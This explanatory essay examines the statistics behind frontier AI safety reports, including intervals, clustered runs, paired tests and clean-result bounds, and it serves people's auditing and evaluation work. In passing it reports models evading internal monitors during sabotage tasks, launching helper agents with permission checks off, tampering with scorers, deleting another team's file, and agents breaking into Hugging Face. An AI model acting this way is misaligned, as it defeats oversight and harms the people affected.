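# Auditing the statistical claims in frontier model safety reports

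## What safety reports claim and how they argue for it

In a safety report, an AI company describes how it tested a new model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and explains why the results justify its plans for the model. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, publish these reports under different names. Anthropic and OpenAI call them "system cards". Google publishes a summary called a "model card" and, according to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, puts the full results in a separate safety report. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists 28 such documents from nine companies, dated April 2025 to September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote 16 of them, and Anthropic's recent ones run to more than 200 pages.

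The developer writes the safety report, but outside groups often test the model too, usually on a tight schedule. The biosecurity group SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final findings on 13 November, four days before the release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

Most safety reports appear on release day, though the text may change afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September and has a change log. Six days later OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and on 22 September it corrected some health results that came from a misconfigured test. Other reports come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics called this a breach of public commitments.

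A company must decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Each of the three companies has a written policy for this decision: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April, describes the company's procedure. Staff run evaluations (defined tests with a scoring rule) on several snapshots, or saved states of the model in training. Subject experts write up the findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Anthropic determined that catastrophic risks remained low for Mythos Preview. It still kept the model from general release because of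 the model's hacking ability, and noted that its policy had not required this.

### Four kinds of claim

A company may claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, such as the ability to speed up AI research. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the heading "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". When a company argues from test results that a model is below a capability threshold, it makes a rule-out claim.

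A safety report may instead claim that the model rarely misbehaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It reports that during the company's internal use, monitoring caught the model working around safety checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks off, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". That means fewer than 100 per million monitored responses, counting only the cases that the monitoring caught.

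Some reports also claim that a model is no worse than an earlier one. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra performed "on par with or better than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, across all safety evaluations. Whether such a claim is true can depend on which earlier model is chosen for the comparison. In Anthropic's own audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5.

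Finally, a company may accept that the model could be dangerous but claim that its safeguards are sufficient. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that its protections made the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

At the launch of Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This statement combines a claim about a rate with a comparison to another model, and the two need different evidence.

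### From score to verdict

All four kinds of claim rest on a chain of premises. For example, in its rule-out claim for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model cannot substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new biological or chemical weapons. Part of the evidence came from specialists who worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

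To conclude from those ratings that the model is "safe enough", a reader has to accept four things. The first is that the score is accurate, so that another panel would have given similar ratings. This is not obvious, because two of the chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The second is that the test measures the model's ability. The participants generally used an earlier helpful-only version (one without refusal training), which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

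The third premise is that the ability stands in a known relation to the threshold. The threshold is a sentence about replacing experts, which Anthropic reworded between April and September, and someone has to decide that a median of 2 falls short of it. The last premise is that being below the threshold means acceptable risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) explains why it might. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of abilities those paths require. A model below the threshold cannot complete any of them, but this reasoning covers only foreseen paths and can miss lesser kinds of help. Anthropic ruled out the corresponding ability in Mythos Preview but remained uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

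| Premise | What can break it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | Too few items or raters; related results counted as separate ones; failures too rare for the sample to catch | *How precise a reported score is*; *What it shows when no failures are found* |
| The test measures the ability or behaviour | Participants or raters unlike the people who matter; items the model met in training; a model that recognises the test; weak prompts or tools; a faulty grader | *Trials with people and ratings by experts*; *Tests the model has seen and tests it recognises*; *How results change with the prompt, the tools and the grader* |
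| The ability stands in a known relation to the threshold | Vague thresholds; cut-off scores without a clear basis | *How a threshold verdict is reached* |
| Being below the threshold means acceptable risk | Unforeseen paths to harm; too low a standard of proof | *How strong the evidence for safety should be* |

Missing results can weaken any of the four premises, as *What is left out of the report* explains. *What outside auditors can check and what laws require* covers who can detect such omissions.

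Doubts about the premises accumulate in such a chain. If each of the four premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is the probability that this argument for safety succeeds. The probability that the model is safe may be higher, because the model could be safe even if a premise is false.

The other kinds of claim use the same chain with some parts changed. For a claim of rare misbehaviour, the third premise links the rate in testing to the rate in use, and the threshold is the rate the company will tolerate. In a comparison, the earlier model replaces the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a new model may pass because it is broadly less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or because it is similar to one that particular safeguards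 made safe and will have similar safeguards itself. Either way, any error in the old verdict carries over to the new one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). The comparison stayed the same, but by September Anthropic had changed the verdict behind it, rating the alignment risk from its models as low rather than very low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

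### The statistics of a score

An opinion poll has all the statistical parts of a safety test. Suppose a pollster picks 400 of a city's million adults at random and asks whether they support a new bridge. The million adults are the population and the 400 are the sample. If 240 say yes, the estimate of support is 60%. A different 400 people would have given a slightly different figure. The difference between the estimate and the true level of support that is due to chance is called sampling error.

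The typical size of the sampling error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people asked. If 60% of 400 people say yes, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 60%, from 55.2% to 64.8%. If the pollster repeated the whole survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true level of support. To halve the interval's width, the pollster would have to ask four times as many people.

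The formula assumes that observations are independent, meaning that one person's answer must not help predict another's. Suppose the pollster instead visits 100 homes, each with four adults who always agree. The 400 answers carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, so the effective sample size is 100 and the interval widens to between 50.4% and 69.6%. Repeated runs of a model on the same test item can be correlated in a similar way.

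In a safety test, the items are the sample, and the population is every situation of that kind that the model might meet. Unlike pollsters, companies seldom draw their sample at random from that population as it occurs in real use. OpenAI built one of its main sets of test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A confidence interval around a score on this set indicates how much the score might change with another batch of equally hard conversations. It does not give a range for the failure rate in ordinary use, even if OpenAI adds many more conversations of this kind.

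A decision based on a sample can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the city will build the bridge if more than half the sample says yes. If true support is only 48%, a poll of 400 will still show a majority about 20% of the time, and a poll of 1,600 about 5% of the time. Building a bridge that most people oppose is like accepting an unsafe model as safe, which is false assurance. Turning down a bridge that most people want is like treating a safe model as dangerous, which is a false alarm. A stricter rule makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. If the city requires 55% support in a sample of 400, it will approve a bridge with 48% support only about 0.3% of the time, but it will also turn down a bridge with 52% support about seven times in eight. Reducing both mistakes at once takes more data or better data.

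On a test with harmful images and text, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor in the hate category, and described the drop as not statistically significant. That phrase, which is easy to misread, means that sampling error alone could plausibly produce a drop of that size. The model may still have become worse, since a small test would often fail to detect a real decline.

### From missing abilities to sufficient safeguards

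Until the spring of 2025, safety reports usually made a rule-out claim about biological weapons, arguing that the model could not help an attacker enough to matter. By the end of that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had announced that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and they based their safety arguments on safeguards instead. For the new argument to hold, the company has to stop people from misusing the model through its own service, mainly with classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also has to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without classifiers.

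The change has since reached cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level of its cyber scale, so OpenAI could no longer make a rule-out claim for that risk. Both GPT-6.2 models are at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Developers still make rule-out claims, but for the next threshold up. OpenAI placed the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High for AI self-improvement. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon and relies on safeguards for that risk, but argues that the model lacks the ability needed for new weapons.

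A company that assumes its model has a dangerous ability doesn't have to rely on tests that might understate it, but it also has less reason to publish evidence about that ability. Anthropic now says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. It may also skip uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model, for some models that do not advance the frontier.

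The argument for safety therefore depends more on tests of the safeguards, where the population is harder to define because attackers adapt. For example, in one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version of the model with the classifiers off rarely refused the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so on that test the complete system covered the gap in one layer.

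OpenAI relies on this kind of layering, which *Managing frontier AI risk* calls defence in depth. How much the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get through when their failures are unrelated, and 10% when they fail on the same attacks. There is some reason to worry about shared failures, since a more capable model may strain several layers at once. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor, and when instructed to, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. An auditor would want results for the layers combined as well as for each one.

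Anthropic has also changed the form of its verdicts. Under earlier versions of its policy, it had to decide whether each model required the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level", and it described individual evaluations as able to "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic publishes this judgement in regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and the system card for a new model explains how that model changes the assessment.

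In its first report under this policy, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. The company had to rely on performance trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and on the impressions of its own staff. An overall judgement suits such evidence better than a yes-or-no threshold because it leaves room for doubt, but it is much harder to check. In April Anthropic put the risk from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". In September, for Mythos 5.1 and its public version Fable 5.1, it wrote "low, but still not negligible". The April model went only to selected partners, which may justify the difference, but without a probability range for each label, an outsider cannot tell whether the estimate rose by 10% or by a factor of ten.

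## How precise a reported score is

Suppose a company keeps a private test of 33 questions, and its new model answers about 80% of them correctly. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/33), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 14 points either way, from 66% to 94%. If the company had decided that a score of 85% would call for stronger protections, this result would not show whether the model's true score is above or below that threshold. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 680 questions, which would be hard to get because few experts can write them.

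The formula uses only the score and the number of questions, so a reader can often calculate an interval even when the company hasn't reported one. It works well for large tests with middling scores and independent questions, but can be very inaccurate otherwise. Many safety tests are small, have scores near 0 or 100%, or repeat the same items.

### Small tests and extreme scores

The usual formula treats the score as if it came from a bell curve, and uses the observed score to work out how wide that curve is. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, warns that this is a poor approximation for samples smaller than about 30. It is also poor for larger samples when the score is extreme. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of situations of some kind, and a company tests it in 33 of them. About 37% of the time the model will get through without a single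 failure, and the formula will then give an interval of zero width around 0%. Over many such tests, only about 63% of the supposed 95% intervals would contain the true rate. (*What it shows when no failures are found* takes up such results.)

The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed score, with a separate standard error for each candidate rate. With p for the score, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96, its limits are:

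(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the 33-question test it runs from 64% to 90%, a little lower than the usual interval.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval does not rely on the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a score this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a score this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of exact intervals will contain it, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals are narrower, but slightly fewer than 95% of them contain the true rate for some values of that rate.

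*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two results from Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with samples small enough for the choice to matter. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. In another, 14 of 16 said so. The table gives 95% intervals for both results, and for a result of 1 in 25 that comes up below.

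| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 (81%) | 62% to 100.4% | 57% to 93% | 54% to 96% |
| 14 of 16 (88%) | 71% to 103.7% | 64% to 97% | 62% to 98% |
| 1 of 25 (4%) | −3.7% to 11.7% | 0.7% to 19.5% | 0.1% to 20.4% |

A limit above 100% or below 0% is a sign that the usual formula has failed. The other two methods both give a range for the first result from a little over half of such participants to nearly all of them. The two scenarios' intervals overlap so much that there is no reason to think the model mattered more in one than in the other. The exercise also involved teams, and if teammates influenced each other's answers, even the exact intervals are too narrow.

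Arawjo's software for analysing evaluations incorporates Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior assumption about the rate, and uses simulations to check how the intervals perform in small samples. Arawjo says that Bowyer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025. An auditor need not prefer any of these methods, but should ask the company to use one and name it.

### Repeated runs of the same item

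A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so testers often run each item several times. This makes the sample size ambiguous, as Ted Sanders of OpenAI pointed out in a comment reproduced in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025). Sanders imagined a science test with three topics, 150 questions and ten answers to each question. If all 1,500 answers were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of 2 points. If the ten answers to a question were always all right or all wrong, there would effectively be only 150 observations, and the margin would be 6 points. The margin would be wider still if answers to questions on the same topic also tended to be right or wrong together.

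The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one item are. It is 0 when two runs of the same item agree no more often than runs of different items, and 1 when every run of an item gives the same result. For most tests, ρ is somewhere in between. If each item has m runs, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

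If a company runs 25 scenarios ten times each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 250 runs carry as much information as 250/5.5, or about 45, independent runs. Running each scenario only five times would give about 42, and even unlimited runs of the same 25 scenarios could not give more than 25/0.5 = 50. The company would do much better to write new scenarios, because 50 scenarios run five times each also make 250 runs but are equivalent to about 83 independent ones.

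More runs help so little because they reduce only part of the uncertainty. For k items with m runs each, the square of the standard error is:

p(1 − p) × (ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km))

The term ρ/k comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions will shrink it. The other term comes from variation between runs. On the 33-question test with ρ = 0.5, ten runs per question would cut the margin from 14 points to 10, but even unlimited runs would not bring it below 9.6.

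Some error bars may cover only the variation between runs. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic's recent benchmark results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." Bootstrapping means drawing new samples from the data over and over and recalculating the score each time. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common way to calculate confidence intervals. Arawjo complains that readers can't tell from the label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, the label also implies that Anthropic resampled the runs of each problem but kept the set of problems fixed. On the 33-question test with ten runs of each question, a 95% interval calculated that way would have a margin of 3 points instead of 10.

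That narrow interval shows how much the score might change if the company ran the same 33 questions again. A developer might want to know this when checking that an update has broken nothing. But a safety claim usually concerns situations outside the test, so the choice of questions matters too.

Neither part of the formula covers variation between training runs. Sanders's example had only "1 model trained", and the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends repeating the work from different starting points to get a rough lower bound on this kind of uncertainty. Judging one finished model doesn't require this estimate, but a company needs it if it expects its next model to behave well because both were trained the same way.

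### The Gray Swan cheating rates

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

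Each rate is the mean over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 percentage points to its rate. Opus 5.5's entire rate could come from little more than one such scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra's could come from one scenario in which it cheated a fifth of the time.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had exactly five runs, there would be 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate fits, but 4.1% does not, and neither does the 1.1% that Gray Swan gives for GPT-6.2 Sol. Some scenarios probably come in several variants, which would bring the total above 125 runs. However, there are still only 25 scenarios, and they share 11 environments, so results may be correlated between scenarios as well as within them.

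The tracker's front page shows the rates without intervals. Faisal calls the intervals wide and gives one, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but not its confidence level. If it is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. That width would be reasonable if the model cheated occasionally in several scenarios. If one scenario had produced nearly all the cheating, a bootstrap that resampled whole scenarios would have given an interval from 0% to about 12%. So either the cheating was fairly scattered or the calculation treated related runs as independent. Results for each scenario would show which. Faisal writes that Gray Swan publishes its data free for each model and environment, so an outsider should at least be able to check whether the cheating was concentrated in a few environments.

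In the worst case, where all runs of a scenario agree, there are just 25 independent observations. The Wilson interval would then run from 0% to 15% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 1% to 20% for Opus 5.5 and from 43% to 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the best and worst models therefore remains even under the most pessimistic assumption about clustering, but the order of the leaders is uncertain. The range for Opus 5.5 also doesn't show that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon, whose rate of 8.0% is uncertain as well.

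### Comparing two models on the same items

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two models that took the same test. Suppose a company gives its old and new models the same 100 items. The old model handles 88 safely and the new one 80. If these were two unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from an improvement of 2 points to a decline of 18. The company could truthfully write that the difference was not statistically significant. But suppose the results for individual items were these:

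| | New model safe | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model safe** | 79 | 9 |
| **Old model fails** | 1 | 11 |

The two models had the same result on 90 items, so only the other ten can show which model is safer. Of those ten, the new model failed nine and the old model failed the other one. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list among the methods for paired yes-or-no results.

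The same ten items give an interval for the change. If b items got worse and c got better, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here that is √(10 − 64/100)/100, or 3.1 points, and the interval for the decline runs from 2 to 14 points. The new model does seem to be less safe, which the comparison of separate samples did not detect.

Pairing also reduces the number of items needed. McKinney and colleagues advise researchers to calculate in advance how many cases they need to detect a difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a decline like this one, the company would need about 325 items per model with separate samples, but about 120 with pairing.

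OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's drop in the hate category was not statistically significant, but that finding may therefore depend on which comparison the company made. An outsider cannot do the paired calculation from the two percentages alone, so an auditor should ask for the results on each item.

When each item has several runs, the comparison should start from each model's average on each item. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, this gives 25 differences, many of them probably zero. The simplest check is a sign test, which counts how many differences go each way. If none went the other way, Opus 5.5 would have to cheat more than Astra in at least six scenarios for the result to reach the usual 5% level. Comparing more models requires a stricter level. Gray Swan's 20 models make 190 pairs, and even if all 20 cheated equally often, nine or ten pairs would be expected to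 differ at the 5% level by chance.

Some comparisons hold up even when the number of runs is not reported. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The number of runs does not appear beside these figures. But if 48% is a simple share of runs, Sol must have had at least 21, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 48%. If the two models were equally prone to overreach, a gap as large as ten failures in 21 runs against none in 21 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to chance, unless the runs were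 repeats of only a few tasks or GPT-6 Astra had far fewer runs. Estimating how close Astra's true rate is to zero would still require the number of runs.

### Error bars and their labels

Developers have known how to report uncertainty better since at least 2024, when Anthropic published Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Its recommendations, as listed in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations*, include repeated sampling, robust standard errors and enough questions to detect the differences of interest. According to the same article, safety reports still generally lacked intervals in March 2025. Sanders wrote that OpenAI measured error bars internally but left them out of publications because of "bad historical convention and laziness" and the need to write for a worldwide audience. If so, an auditor who asks for intervals may only be asking the company to publish figures it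 already has. Academic practice was not much better. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical tests.

Error bars have since become more common, but Arawjo finds that nearly all of them show one standard error on either side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but people read it as almost certain to contain it. Suppose two models score 70% and 77%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The bars run from 67% to 73% and from 74% to 80%, so they do not overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 15 points, which includes zero, so the models may be equally good.

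Doubling the length of one-standard-error bars roughly turns them into 95% intervals, but readers can then wrongly assume that two models don't differ because their intervals overlap slightly. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the gap between the scores is so large that two equally good models would show it by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Someone who wants to compare two models should look at an interval for the difference between their scores.

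The table shows how much information accompanies some recent results. The entries for Google DeepMind, METR and Anthropic's benchmarks come from Arawjo. METR is a research group that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

| Published result | What accompanies it | What a reader needs in order to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: participants' answers about Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes them | Counts of 13 and 14 out of 16 | Whether teammates answered independently |
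| Anthropic: benchmark scores | Error bars from resampling "within problems" | Whether they are standard errors or intervals, and at what confidence level |
| OpenAI: overreach by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Percentages alone | The number of tasks, and of runs per task |
| Google DeepMind: accuracy of a mathematics system | Standard errors | A reminder to double them |
| Gray Swan: cheating rates | 25 scenarios, five repeats of each variant, and a range | The confidence level, and whether the calculation allows for clustering |
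| METR: length of tasks | 95% confidence intervals, labelled as such | Nothing more about the label |

Anthropic reports bare counts without intervals, but an auditor can calculate an interval from them, which is impossible with a percentage alone. An unlabelled error bar can be worse than none if the reader assumes it means more than it does. Arawjo came across only one report, METR's, that used 95% intervals as its error bars, and those bars were so faint that they were easy to miss.

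### When bias is larger than sampling error

A flawed test can be wrong by much more than its sampling error, and a developer might argue from this that intervals hardly matter. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average. When Kouremetis discounted the passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, the average fell to 26.1%. The original score was therefore about 15 percentage points too high as a measure of what the models could solve without cheating.

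The study covered 1,518 runs, one for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts, so 506 runs used the ordinary prompt. Because the models all attempted the same tasks, these runs may not be independent. If they were, the average of 41.5% would have a margin of error of only 4 points, much smaller than the bias. If models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with ρ = 0.5, the 506 runs give about as much precision as 44 independent ones, and the margin is 15 points, as large as the bias.

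A safety report usually covers a single model, and one model's score of 41.5% on 23 tasks has a margin of error of 20 points. Correcting the bias would leave most of that margin, so the developer's reply fails for tests of this size. The reply is stronger for larger tests. With 2,300 independent tasks, the margin would shrink to 2 points but the bias would still be 15 points, and a narrow interval around the wrong number could make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

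A company also can't count on bias cancelling out when it compares models. In the study, cheating inflated some models' scores by as much as five times and left one model's score unchanged. Calculating an interval takes seconds once the results are in, but finding such a bias takes careful reading of the logs. *How results change with the prompt, the tools and the grader* covers other biases of this kind.

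The estimate of the bias can also have sampling error. Kouremetis audited every run and found that 37.1% of the passes came from cheating. An auditor who read only 50 randomly chosen passing runs would have had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

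## What it shows when no failures are found

A model that gets through a test without a single failure may still have a true failure rate well above zero. The result does limit how high that rate can plausibly be, and anyone who knows the number of independent trials can calculate the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

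p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 medical paper.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.574%, and the shortcut (3/520) gives 0.577%. A failure rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 failures in a million comparable requests. The two-sided exact interval has an upper limit of 0.71%, so a company should say which it used.

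The number of runs determines how much GPT-6 Astra's 0% overreach rate means. If it came from 21 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 13%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs.

### How far a clean result should shift opinion

Failure rates above the upper bound are hard to reconcile with the result, but the bound doesn't measure how strongly the result favours a safer model over a riskier one. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

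Kaur compares a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 0.54% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower, so a clean result is 13.7 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two rates were considered equally likely before the test, the lower one now has a probability of 93%.

The same test is nearly useless for distinguishing between lower failure rates. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests passes all 520 prompts 94.9% of the time, and one that fails once in 20,000 passes them all 97.4% of the time. The ratio is 1.03 to 1, so passing raises the probability that the model has the lower of these two rates from 50% to only 50.6%.

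The logarithm of the ratio is close to np/2, so when failures become ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many trials to be equally informative. Kaur's sample sizes, which the formulas reproduce exactly, show how quickly this becomes expensive:

| What a clean result would show | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift 2 to 1 towards half the rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
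| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift 10 to 1 towards half the rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift 100 to 1 towards half the rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is enough for every row at a rate of 1%, but only for the first row at 0.1%. (*How strong the evidence for safety should be* discusses which row to demand.)

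Kaur chose half the rate because safety reports most often claim a reduction of about 50%. That suits comparisons of a new model with an old one. For a release decision, it is more natural to compare a failure rate the company could not accept with the rate it believes the model has, and the gap between them may be much wider or narrower. Shifting the odds by a factor of 10 against a failure rate of 1% takes 458 trials without a failure if the alternative is 0.5%, 230 if the alternative is a model that never fails, and 2,281 if the alternative is 0.9%.

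Small tests provide little evidence about rare failures, whichever alternative is chosen. Even when the alternative is a model that never fails, 520 prompts without a failure favor it over a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by only 1.05 to 1, so Kaur's main conclusion still holds. But the ratio shows only which of the two rates fits the result better, and both may fit badly. Zero failures on 520 prompts would be surprising at a rate of 0.5% as well as at 1%, so the true rate is probably lower than both.

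### One failure against a clean result

Suppose the model fails once in the 520 trials. If p is the higher failure rate and q the lower, the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is (p/q) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − 1). For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by 1.54 to 1, while a clean result would have favoured the lower rate by 1.30 to 1, so the failure is stronger evidence. If the lower rate is always half the higher, the two results are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Above that, according to Kaur, the clean result is stronger.

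The algebra is right, but one of Kaur's main examples is easy to misread. Kaur writes that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. But a model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, by 6.8 to 1. Kaur notes elsewhere that a single failure stops counting against the model once the higher rate reaches twice the crossing rate, about 0.27%. So a clean result outweighs an opposing failure only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

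Comparing a rate with half that rate matters far more here, because it caps the weight of one failure at 2 to 1, however rare failures are. If the comparison is instead between one failure in 10,000 requests and one in a million, a single failure in 520 trials favours the higher rate by 95 to 1, while a clean result favours the lower rate by 1.05 to 1. This helps explain why a few incidents can change a verdict based on many clean tests, as when Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

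### What counts as one trial

All these calculations depend on the number of independent trials. When an expert tries to break a model's safeguards, each attempt usually builds on the last, and Kaur argues that the whole campaign is then one trial. Suppose five experts each make 100 linked attempts and none succeeds. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.6% if these count as 500 trials, but 45% if they count as five. The 45% is the highest plausible chance that another such campaign would succeed, which is usually what matters for deliberate misuse. To count more trials, the company has to run new campaigns with new experts who don't know what the others tried.

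Even in simple tests, it can be unclear what counts as one trial. As Kaur reports, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 described a test with 328 prompts, four of which drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response applies to someone who asks once, while the rate per prompt applies to someone who asks five times and keeps the worst answer. Readers also can't treat the 1,640 responses as independent, because about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful.

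### Repeated attempts

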